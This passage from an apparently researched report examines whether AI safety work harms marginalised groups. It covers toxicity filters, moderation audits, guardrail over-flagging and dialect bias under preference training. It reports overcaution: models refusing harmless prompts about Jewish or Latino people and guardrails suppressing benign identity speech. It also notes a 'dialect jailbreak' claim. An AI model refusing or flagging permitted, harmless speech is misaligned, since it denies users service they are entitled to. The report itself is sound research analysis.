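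Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating. The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
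|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only result that fits the distraction argument is a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

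*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post, cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. The experiments tested the effect of reading a few headlines once, not of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk highly without giving anything up, whereas a legislator or research director has to choose among them. The ratings of immediate harms combined bias with misinformation and job losses, so they could hide a change in concern about discrimination alone.

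Talking about everyday harms instead of extinction would not necessarily help marginalised groups. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when messages describe harms closer to people's daily lives. Their examples are lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health, not discrimination.

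### Money and staff

Public concern and paper counts don't measure funding, and the available funding figures are hard to compare. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, another LessWrong post, estimates that funders gave $111.2 million to AI safety in 2024, including $63.6 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The estimate covers only research on risks from advanced AI and excludes fairness, privacy and ethics by design. It also omits what companies spend on their own safety staff.

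Work on the social effects of AI has different funders from safety research. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* reported in 2023 that donors had already committed hundreds of millions of dollars to ethical AI. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, then announced a five-year, $500 million initiative called Humanity AI. That is about $100 million a year, close to the estimate for safety. But the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) lists the initiative's areas as the arts, labour, democracy, education and security, so it's unclear how much will go to research on discrimination. The foundations' shared fund had reached only about $18 million by May 2026, with $8 million awarded to 12 organisations, according to Cummings's *10 of the Biggest U.S. Foundations Just Pooled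 $18 Million* (2026).

None of the ten foundations appears among the named safety funders, which makes it less likely that safety research is growing with money these donors used to give to fairness. The two fields could still compete for new donors, or for public money, since the US National Science Foundation accounts for $10 million of the safety total.

The two concerns are more likely to compete inside a single organisation. A company with a fixed number of people to test a model before release must decide how many check it for bias and how many check whether it helps users make biological weapons. Companies seldom publish how they divide staff or computing time between the two, so outsiders can't tell how often one kind of testing has replaced the other.

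The distraction argument is therefore strongest as a claim about particular organisations with limited staff, time or space. In one documented case, the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias from its 2026 edition, though the loss to marginalised groups depends on whether others take up the subject. Some government bodies have also changed their remits. To show that the same thing has happened inside a company, a critic would need to know which bias tests it stopped running, or never started, when it expanded its work on catastrophic risks.

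## How toxicity filters and guardrails treat marginalised users

Safety work could hurt marginalised groups indirectly, by taking staff away from tests for bias. Toxicity filters and guardrails affect them directly, by influencing which posts a platform removes and which questions a chatbot answers. A filter can block harmless text (a false positive) or let abuse through (a false negative). Both errors can harm people in marginalised groups, because they are frequent targets of abuse and filters often mistake their harmless messages for it.

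### Why filters block harmless text

Developers usually train a toxicity classifier on a large collection of comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless. The classifier learns any pattern that helps it match those labels, including some that have nothing to do with abuse.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to two biases in the labelled data. Sampling bias arises because abuse often targets marginalised groups, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in toxic comments. Annotation bias arises because annotators are often unfamiliar with African American English (AAE) and mislabel harmless sentences in it as toxic.

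*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found an extreme skew in HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech. Of the sentences examined that contained neutral words for marginalised groups, 85% were labelled as hate. A classifier trained on such data can do well by treating the word "gay" as a sign of hate, and it may then give "my sister is gay" a high hate score. It may also give a low score to abuse that contains no identity word or slur. For example, one sentence in a test set makes the plainly racist claim that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin, without naming a race.

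Suppose a platform receives 10,000 messages about each of two groups, and 5% of the messages about each group are abusive. Its filter catches 80% of the abuse in both cases, but it wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless messages about group A and 8% of those about group B. The loss to each group is

harmless messages lost = all messages × (1 − share abusive) × false-positive rate

| | Group A | Group B |
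|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | 500 | 500 |
| Abusive messages blocked | 400 | 400 |
| Harmless messages | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 190 | 760 |
| Share of blocked messages that were harmless | 32% | 66% |

Both groups get the same protection, but group B loses four times as many harmless messages. The filter classifies 94% of the 20,000 messages correctly, so a company that checked only overall accuracy would see no problem. The company could save some of group B's harmless messages by making the filter less strict, but more abuse would then get through.

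### What detoxification did to GPT-2

Xu and colleagues studied developers' attempts to "detoxify" a language model, meaning to make it produce less toxic text. They applied four methods to GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI:

- training it further on harmless comments, so that it would forget toxic language
- adjusting its internal signals as it wrote, to steer it away from text that a classifier considered toxic
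- combining its predictions with those of a smaller model trained on harmless text
- generating ten continuations and keeping the one that a classifier scored as least toxic

All four methods relied on the same set of labelled comments. Xu and colleagues first measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text. When they adjusted the model's internal signals, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, but by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

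The results for African American English (AAE) were worse. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English. With the smaller helper model at a strong setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

Perplexity is a poor guide to what a reader would notice, so Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets with those of the original GPT-2. Half of the tweets were in AAE. Every method reduced toxicity but also lowered quality, especially when the tweet was in AAE. The models were especially likely to change the subject. For example, one model continued an AAE tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman by writing about heaven and Michigan.

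Part of the loss probably came from training the methods on comments like those on news sites and testing them on tweets. The crowdworkers may also have known little AAE, which would make their ratings of its fluency less reliable. GPT-2 is far weaker than any current chatbot, so the size of these effects is only of historical interest, but the underlying problem is still relevant because developers still train filters on labelled text.

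### Audits of commercial moderation services

Many websites pay an outside service to score each post for categories such as hate, then decide what score is high enough to remove a post. Hartmann and colleagues audited five of these services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. The table gives the services' error rates on two sets of text, each half toxic and half harmless. The toxic text in Civil Comments is mostly explicit abuse, while in ToxiGen it is coded hate, much of it written by a language model.

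| Service | Explicit: harmless text flagged | Explicit: toxic text missed | Coded: harmless text flagged | Coded: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | about 54% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Hartmann and colleagues report OpenAI's miss rate on coded hate as 33.2%, but their accuracy figure of 70.3% implies a miss rate of about 54%, so the table uses 54%.

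The services caught between 72% and 98% of the explicit abuse, which helps the people targeted. They did much worse on coded hate. Only Google's service caught more than half of it, and that service also flagged 39% of the harmless text.

The services tended to flag harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and most of the services often missed hate against disabled people. In the worst case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flagged sentences were harmless.

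To rule out that such differences arose because the sentences about one group were harder to judge, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the identity word in a sentence and compared the scores. Replacing the majority term with "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino people often scored slightly lower than "white".

They also read a sample of 928 false positives. Depending on the service, 6–9% were counter-speech, which argues against hate, and up to 10% were reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. They thought another 2–13% were hateful after all, so the published false-positive rates are probably a little too high.

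The category a filter assigns to blocked text can reflect a stereotype. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation systems and found that they wrongly suppressed identity-related speech more often than other speech. The systems were more likely to flag text about disability as self-harm or a health matter, and text about religions other than Christianity as violent or hateful.

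How a user is treated also depends on which system a website uses. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups, and found that identical sentences received markedly different scores. A summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence praising the group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

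### Language models as moderators

Google's subsidiary Jigsaw built Perspective API, which many researchers have used to measure toxicity. It will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Platforms are replacing such classifiers with language models that apply a written policy to each post. In principle, a model that takes context into account should be better at distinguishing a slur used as an insult from a reclaimed one.

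Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether eight systems could recognise reclaimed slurs in 300 posts containing the n-word, a homophobic slur or a sexist slur. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and they considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would therefore be right about 59% of the time. Only two systems beat that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The systems agreed with the community least on the n-word, where nearly all of them did worse than chance.

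The task was harder for the models than for the human judges, who had to assume that the writer belonged to the group. A moderation system often can't determine this. WildGuard, one of the worst performers, flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers designed it to check requests to a chatbot rather than posts.

The added definitions made Google's ShieldGemma much better at recognising reclaimed uses, but mainly by making it more lenient. The average probability it gave that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it would also let more abuse through. The definitions made two other models perform worse.

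*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows that models differ widely in the errors they make. On the same set of about 1,400 items, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless ones and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. A platform that replaced Llama with OLMo would therefore silence fewer people but expose many more to abuse. Four dedicated guardrails raised fewer false alarms than the general models, but several missed more harm of the kinds their documentation did not cover.

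In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guardrails and four filters that developers use to clean training data on web text, to see whether they treated groups differently. All three guardrails flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often than those mentioning cisgender people. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged 38% of the former and 21.5% of the latter. It also flagged 30% of sentences mentioning women and 19% of those mentioning men. If developers remove such text before training and then block it in the finished product, these groups become less visible in both the training data and the product.

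The comparison used only sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged, so these rates don't describe ordinary web pages. They also aren't false-positive rates. The most striking result is that Llama Guard flagged 96% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans. The source of the text is a likely explanation, because a list of sexual words matched 99% of the same sentences, and many of them may have come from pornography or advertisements for sex.

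Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91% of those the guardrails flagged. This is good evidence that guardrails remove more than some readers would. But Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences that the systems disagreed on, and the students were deciding what to keep in training data, not what a chatbot should say to a user.

### Which requests a chatbot refuses

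Refusals can protect marginalised groups. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) turned abusive requests from an existing dataset into 800 templates with a blank for the target, such as a request for an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs. They filled the blank with 41 groups and sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The models generally refused most often when the target was transgender, Jewish, Muslim or Mexican, and less often when it was men, Americans or Christians. However, GPT-4o's differences by gender could have been due to chance.

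Safety measures protect several marginalised groups better than they protect majorities, at least against openly abusive requests. Khorramrouz and Levy consider this difference a bias because models should refuse every such request. They also cite earlier research in which models refused unsafe requests more accurately in some languages than in others.

The same caution can make a chatbot less useful to the people it protects. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 openly available models on harmful and harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people and 12% of those mentioning Latinos. When a prompt expressed pride in being Jewish, an earlier Llama model replied that it would not say anything discriminatory.

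Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Their clearest evidence is that Airavata, an Indian model, gave unsafe answers to 9% of hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities. But among the groups they compare, Llama-3.1-8B's highest rate was only 0.2%, for prompts about women, and DeepSeek-R1-7B's was 0.6%, for prompts about Jewish people. The two language models that judged the answers also disagreed substantially about which were unsafe, so differences this small are weak evidence.

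Their results suggest that developers can reduce both types of error. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% and gave unsafe answers to 0.16%. Across all 21 models, there was almost no correlation between the two rates.

Refusals may also depend on who is asking. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete 2,219 sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. Some prompts stated the user's race or nationality, while others were written in AAE, Singaporean English or standard American English without stating the user's identity. Qwen-3 never refused, but Google's Gemma 3 failed to complete far more sentences for users who said they were Black than for those who wrote in AAE. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", in which prompts written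 in dialect get past safety filters that react to explicit identity words.

Their own counts support a simpler explanation, that the improvement came from leaving out the personal details and not from writing in AAE. Gemma evaded the task 630 times when the user said he was Black and 116 times when he wrote in AAE, but only 95 times when he wrote in standard English and said nothing about himself. The user got worse service when he said he was Black, but safety filters may not be the cause, because 98% of the failures were responses such as asking for "the full prompt" and only 38 were outright refusals.

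Haq and Saldías found that answers to AAE instructions were also slightly more negative than answers to standard English instructions, which could mean weaker protection. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) suggests that safeguards can reduce differences linked to dialect. It compared a standard version of Llama 3.1 8B with one whose safeguards had been removed. When questions were in AAE, the version without safeguards gave explanations that scored 11% higher on reading ease, a sign that it was simplifying its language more for AAE speakers. Accuracy barely changed. However, this comparison covers only answers to AAE questions, so the version without safeguards may have simplified its answers to everyone.

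### A repair that works from outside the filter

A company that rents a moderation service usually can't retrain it. Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, designed a repair for this situation while working at Google. Their goal was counterfactual fairness, which here means that a text should get the same score when only the identity in it changes. They measured failures with the average counterfactual variance:

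ACV = (1/N) × Σ Var(Cᵢ)

Each Cᵢ is the set of scores for versions of one text that differ only in the identity they mention, and N is the number of such sets. For example, before the repair, the classifier gave a request for a funny meme celebrating Jewish culture a hate score of 0.39 and the Catholic version 0.02, a variance of about 0.034. After the repair, the scores were 0.01 and 0, with a variance close to zero. A classifier that gave every text the same score would have an ACV of zero but be useless, so ACV is meaningful only alongside a test of accuracy.

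The repair is a small extra model, called an ensemble, that combines the scores of existing classifiers. Sturman and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They ran each text through three existing classifiers and collected 34 scores, for categories such as "threat" and "identity attack".
2. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to turn those 34 numbers into scores for hate, toxicity, sexual content and violence.
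3. They checked this first version for groups whose harmless texts scored too high or whose abuse scored too low.
4. They added copies of the training texts with other identities swapped in, gave more weight to the groups with the worst errors, and trained the ensemble again.

The repair leaves the original classifiers unchanged and trains the ensemble to rely less on the scores that treat groups unequally. In the first version, two biased scores accounted for more than 70% of the influence on the ensemble's hate rating, and the repair reduced their share.

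The repair cut the ACV by 66% for hate and 62% for violence. Accuracy at separating hateful from harmless text, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, fell by 1.8% on the original test set but rose by about 14% on a version with identities swapped. The repair could reduce both false alarms and missed harmful requests. The score for a question about advising someone who was coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02, while the score for a request to write a threatening letter to Latinos rose from 0.11 to 0.94.

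These gains may be larger than a company would see in practice, because a language model wrote or rewrote much of the training and test text. The method also covers only English text about race, religion, gender identity and sexual orientation. It could be extended to disability, but AAE would be harder because dialect runs through a whole sentence and can't be changed by swapping one word, such as "gay" for "straight".

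In other respects the repair looks well suited to use in products. It takes little compute to train, needs no access to a classifier's internals, and lets each company choose its own threshold. Sturman and colleagues tested it on two of Google's internal classifiers after consulting their developers, but they don't report that Google or anyone else has used it in a product.

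## How preference training changes what bias a model shows

Unlike the ensemble that Sturman and colleagues built, preference training changes the chatbot itself. Developers rely on it to make answers harmless. Racist answers are harmful, so researchers have tested whether this training also makes models fair, mainly by comparing two kinds of bias. Overt bias appears when a prompt names a group, for example when a model describes Black people as lazy. Covert bias appears when the prompt only hints at the group, for example through a dialect.

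### From a rater's choice to a chatbot's answer

Before preference training, developers usually train the model on examples of good answers. The reward model then learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts which of two answers raters will choose. The usual formula is

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater picks A, and a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model and train the language model directly on raters' choices.

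Group bias can enter through the choice of raters. Suppose 100 people compare two replies to a message in African American English (AAE). Reply A corrects the user's grammar before answering, and reply B just answers. Of the 80 raters who don't speak AAE, 60 prefer A, while 18 of the 20 who do speak it prefer B. Reply A wins by 62 votes to 38, so a reward model trained on these votes scores it about 0.49 points higher. Training then pushes the chatbot towards A for everyone, even though nine in ten of the AAE speakers preferred B. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders can rarely find out who the raters were.

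In preference training, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, but discrimination is often a difference between the answers to two different prompts. If a chatbot gives a cover letter four out of five in standard American English and gives the same letter three out of five in African American English, either score looks reasonable on its own, and no rater sees both. A rater can easily spot a slur in a single answer, so preference training is much better suited to teaching a model to avoid slurs than to teaching it to treat two people alike.

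### How reward models score dialects

A reward model can also be less accurate in one dialect than in another. Mire and colleagues had 17 reward models choose the better answer in each of 1,843 pairs, first in standard English and then in a machine translation into African American English (AAE). All 17 were less accurate in AAE. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

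Some of the errors weakened protection against harmful requests, while others made responses less helpful. One reward model scored a refusal higher when someone asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher when the request was in AAE. Another scored a sympathetic reply higher when someone asked in standard English where to have a sick dog put down, but scored a flat refusal higher when the exchange was in AAE.

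All 17 models also scored standard English answers above AAE ones, even in reply to an AAE prompt. This result is less certain because AAE-speaking students had rated one of the translation methods only three out of five for naturalness, so the reward models may have scored the translated answers lower because they read oddly. On tweets and other texts written by people, nine models scored the AAE version higher, six scored the standard version higher and two showed no significant preference.

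Some AAE speakers may not want a chatbot to answer in AAE. Mire and colleagues cite Finch and colleagues (2025), whose AAE-speaking participants found an AAE chatbot less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is easier to call a harm, because it affects whether the answer is useful or safe.

### The matched-guise experiments of 2024

The best-known evidence of covert bias comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched guise, a technique for studying human prejudice. Listeners hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers, so any difference in the judgements must come from the dialect.

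Hofmann and colleagues gave 12 models 2,019 tweets in AAE and their translations into standard English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The score for each word was

association = average of log [P(word | AAE text) / P(word | standard English text)]

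A positive score means the model links the word more strongly with AAE. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after an AAE tweet and 1% after its translation, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

GPT-2 and two other early models linked African American English (AAE) most strongly with words such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which white American students had also chosen for Black people in a 1933 survey. The models also linked AAE with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time when those words were in AAE and 62.1% when they were in standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for standard English.

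Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard text doesn't fully explain the stereotypes. The mock trials are a poor guide to real courts because each verdict was based on a single tweet, which no judge would accept as enough to decide a case.

They compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5 to see what the feedback changed. The table shows how favourable the most strongly linked words were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

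| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Words linked to African Americans by name (overt) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Words linked to AAE (covert) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, overt stereotypes became much more positive and covert ones hardly changed. Hofmann and colleagues correctly say that human feedback "exacerbates" the gap between the two, but the gap grew because overt bias fell. They also write that models trained this way show stronger covert prejudice, although their comparison found no significant difference in its strength (p = 0.3). This is only one pair of models, now long out of date, and the two may have differed in ways other than human feedback.

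### What retests on newer models found

Newer models still show covert dialect bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, between January and March 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each in an AAE and a standard English version. On average, they called the AAE version professional in tone 77 percentage points less often, and its writer hireable 31 points less often. Every model favoured the standard English versions on both questions.

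The first figure partly reflects convention, since many people use "professional" to mean "in standard English". That explanation works less well for intelligence. 16 of the 19 models attributed intelligence less often to the writer of the AAE version, and the average gap across all the models was 18 points. Törnberg made the AAE versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may read less naturally than what people write themselves.

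When Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography, however, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by an average of three points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors most often look for but not the less visible one. Even for names, the correction was narrow, because 18 of the models still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg's explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the study did not compare any model before and after preference training.

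How a user asks the question also changes the size of the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer models rate Hofmann and colleagues' tweets on 12 traits, using a scale from one to five. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they generally gave AAE worse ratings, but most of the gaps were small or moderate. When they saw both dialect versions of a tweet together, the gaps usually grew, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect size rose by 52%. Some other versions of Llama showed smaller covert gaps in the side-by-side test. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants is closer to the side-by-side comparison, though real applicants don't submit the same text in two dialects.

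In that test, telling the model which tweet was in AAE often made the ratings even worse. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group without showing any dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled a tweet that was written in AAE, so the model had both the label and the dialect.

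Bias can also affect how a model continues someone's writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six openly available models on 17,479 tweets and found that all six favoured standard English continuations even after text in African American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of them chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". A writing assistant with this tendency would gradually replace the user's dialect.

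### Whether preference training causes the problem

These retests examined only finished models, so they cannot show what preference training contributed. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) measured bias in Llama 3 8B before and after preference training. They applied three different training methods, using a public dataset of choices about helpful and harmless answers.

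None of the methods changed covert bias much. This bias was less uniformly negative than Hofmann and colleagues had found, since Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English (AAE) and neutral ones with standard English. Overt bias shifted more easily, but in every model tested, the traits most strongly linked with African Americans remained unfavourable on average. Training for longer, using other datasets or translating the answers into AAE made little difference.

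This is good evidence that ordinary preference data don't remove covert bias. Preference training might still be able to, because even the translated data did not reward the model for treating the two dialects alike, and Barnhart and colleagues used far less training than a large company would.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, make the stronger claim that alignment increases covert bias. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after Meta aligned it, using 9,232 prompts. The implicit prompts asked the model to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The explicit prompts asked how strongly it agreed that "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet".

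| Llama 3 70B | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype (0% is unbiased) | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Matches "black" with the negative word (50% is unbiased) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Their explanation is that the aligned model doesn't detect race in the implicit prompts, so they don't trigger the caution it learned in training. To test this, they copied the internal signals for "black" and "white" from a smaller Llama 3 model into a question about whether a word meant a race or a colour. Signals from the aligned version made the answer more likely to be colour, while signals from the unaligned version favoured neither meaning strongly.

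If the model takes "black" to be a colour, however, matching it with guilt or weapons may reflect colour symbolism rather than a judgement about Black people. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model chose the anti-Black match only 38.5% of the time, which is below the unbiased level. Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text that users will read, but it is little help in predicting how the model would treat a named applicant. Some of the unaligned model's answers may also have been random, which would bring its scores closer to 50%.

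Their remedy makes the model more aware of race, whereas most debiasing methods try to remove racial associations. They fine-tuned the early layers of the smaller model on 431 examples, each pairing a prompt that used "black" and "white" ambiguously with an answer that treated the words as races. Anti-Black matches fell from 97.3% to 42.3%, and biased answers to race questions from the BBQ question-answering benchmark fell from 46.5% to 26.4%. The model failed to give a clear answer 3.7% of the time, up from 0.7%.

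Many of the examples probably also taught the model about discrimination, since one described how workplace policies affect Black and white employees differently. Copying in race-related signals without retraining tests the explanation more cleanly, and it had a smaller effect, reducing anti-Black matches to 71.2%.

### Transgender and non-binary people

*Learning from the Outliers* (Ovalle, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, compares how often aligned models portrayed transgender and non-binary people negatively with how often they portrayed other men and women that way. The models continued sentences that disclosed a person's gender, using wording Ovalle collected from a wiki about non-binary people.

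DPO alone usually narrowed the gap, but most models that had gone through both fine-tuning on example answers and DPO had a wider gap than the original model. Barnhart and colleagues also found that the earlier fine-tuning made a model's existing biases harder to change. Some of the damage that people attribute to preference training may therefore come from the fine-tuning before it.

Some changes were much larger than the averages. For one prompt, the share of negative continuations rose from 5% to at least 90% after DPO. An automatic measure of negativity may count a sympathetic account of discrimination as negative, so it matters what the texts say. Companies could easily have missed the problem. Ovalle found that the bias tests developers had used on 15 leading models covered differences between men and women thoroughly but included little on other gender identities.

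### Why stereotype scores improve

Preference training reduces some bias. Haq and Saldías describe research by Bai and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard tests such as BBQ and mostly refused to agree with stereotypes. Llama 3 70B's bias on explicit prompts fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. These improvements matter to users because a chatbot that endorses racist claims can insult people and encourage others to believe the claims.

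However, Bai and colleagues found that the same models still made stereotyped associations in indirect tests, most of all about race. The design of BBQ helps explain both results. The right answer to many of its questions, such as the one about the slim and the obese patient, is that nobody can tell, and a model can learn to give that answer whenever a question contrasts two groups. This good habit doesn't help when a model scores a single applicant whose dialect is the only clue to race, because no group is named in the prompt and the answer must be a number.

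GPT-3's bias against Muslims followed a similar pattern, reappearing when researchers used personal names. Sun and colleagues' remedy did reduce both overt and covert bias, so a model can score low on overt tests and also have little covert bias. But a good BBQ score alone is weak evidence that a model treats people equally.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps could reduce bias if the model uses them to rule out dialect as irrelevant to the question, or increase it if an early step contains a stereotype that later steps build on.

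The evidence is too thin to decide between these possibilities. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) devote about eight pages to safety and less than one to fairness. They conclude that reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as other models in safety, robustness and privacy, but their summary draws no conclusion about fairness. They also report that reasoning models can amplify mistakes in their reasoning instead of correcting them, though the research they cite was about false statements, not social bias.

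Models that reason before they answer can still show dialect bias. GPT-5 was among the 19 models that rated AAE writers as less hireable, and a reasoning model from DeepSeek was among the six that favoured standard English continuations. Neither study tested whether the bias would have been larger without reasoning. A researcher could test this by giving one model the same pairs of texts with reasoning switched on and off.

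Wang and colleagues explain that developers often teach models to reason by automatically rewarding correct answers, for example in mathematics. This removes human raters, who are one source of bias, but a program can't check whether a judgement about an applicant was fair the way it can check a mathematical answer.

### What carries over from safety training

Some safety research methods also work well for fairness. The remedy in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses activation steering, an interpretability technique that changes a model's behaviour by adding to its internal signals. It takes the average difference between the signals for AAE and standard English versions of 7,000 tweets, then adds that difference at four layers while the model runs. This increased the models' tendency to continue AAE text in AAE about twice as much as the best alternative did, with little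 loss of fluency in standard English.

The method doesn't require retraining, but it does require access to the model's internal signals. Black users in earlier research wanted to choose when a chatbot uses AAE, so a product would need to offer steering as a setting. The experiment measured which dialect the model would write in, not whether it would judge an AAE speaker fairly.

Kondapally and colleagues tried to correct the judgements themselves. They recorded the ratings that Llama 3.1 8B gave to standard English tweets, then trained it to give the AAE versions the same ratings. The gaps between the two versions' ratings shrank for about half of the 12 traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but widened for eight when it rated both versions together.

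Harmlessness training therefore improves what a rater can judge from a single answer, such as whether it contains a slur or endorses a stereotype. It doesn't teach a model to treat people equally, because the usual training data doesn't reward it for giving two people the same answer. Developers who want equal treatment have to train and test with matched prompts, including side-by-side comparisons if customers will use the model to rank people.

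## Why debiasing methods often fail outside the laboratory

Researchers have published many methods for making models treat people equally, but companies seldom seem to adopt them. One explanation is that the methods lower a bias score in an experiment but don't work reliably in a product. If this is the main reason, adoption would stay low even if companies cared more about bias.

### Bias scores that don't predict behaviour

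Intrinsic bias tests examine the model itself, for example by checking whether its internal signals for "engineer" are closer to those for "he" or for "she". Extrinsic tests examine what the model does in a task, such as scoring job applicants. Intrinsic tests are convenient because researchers can run them without knowing how the model will be used, but a better intrinsic score doesn't guarantee fairer behaviour.

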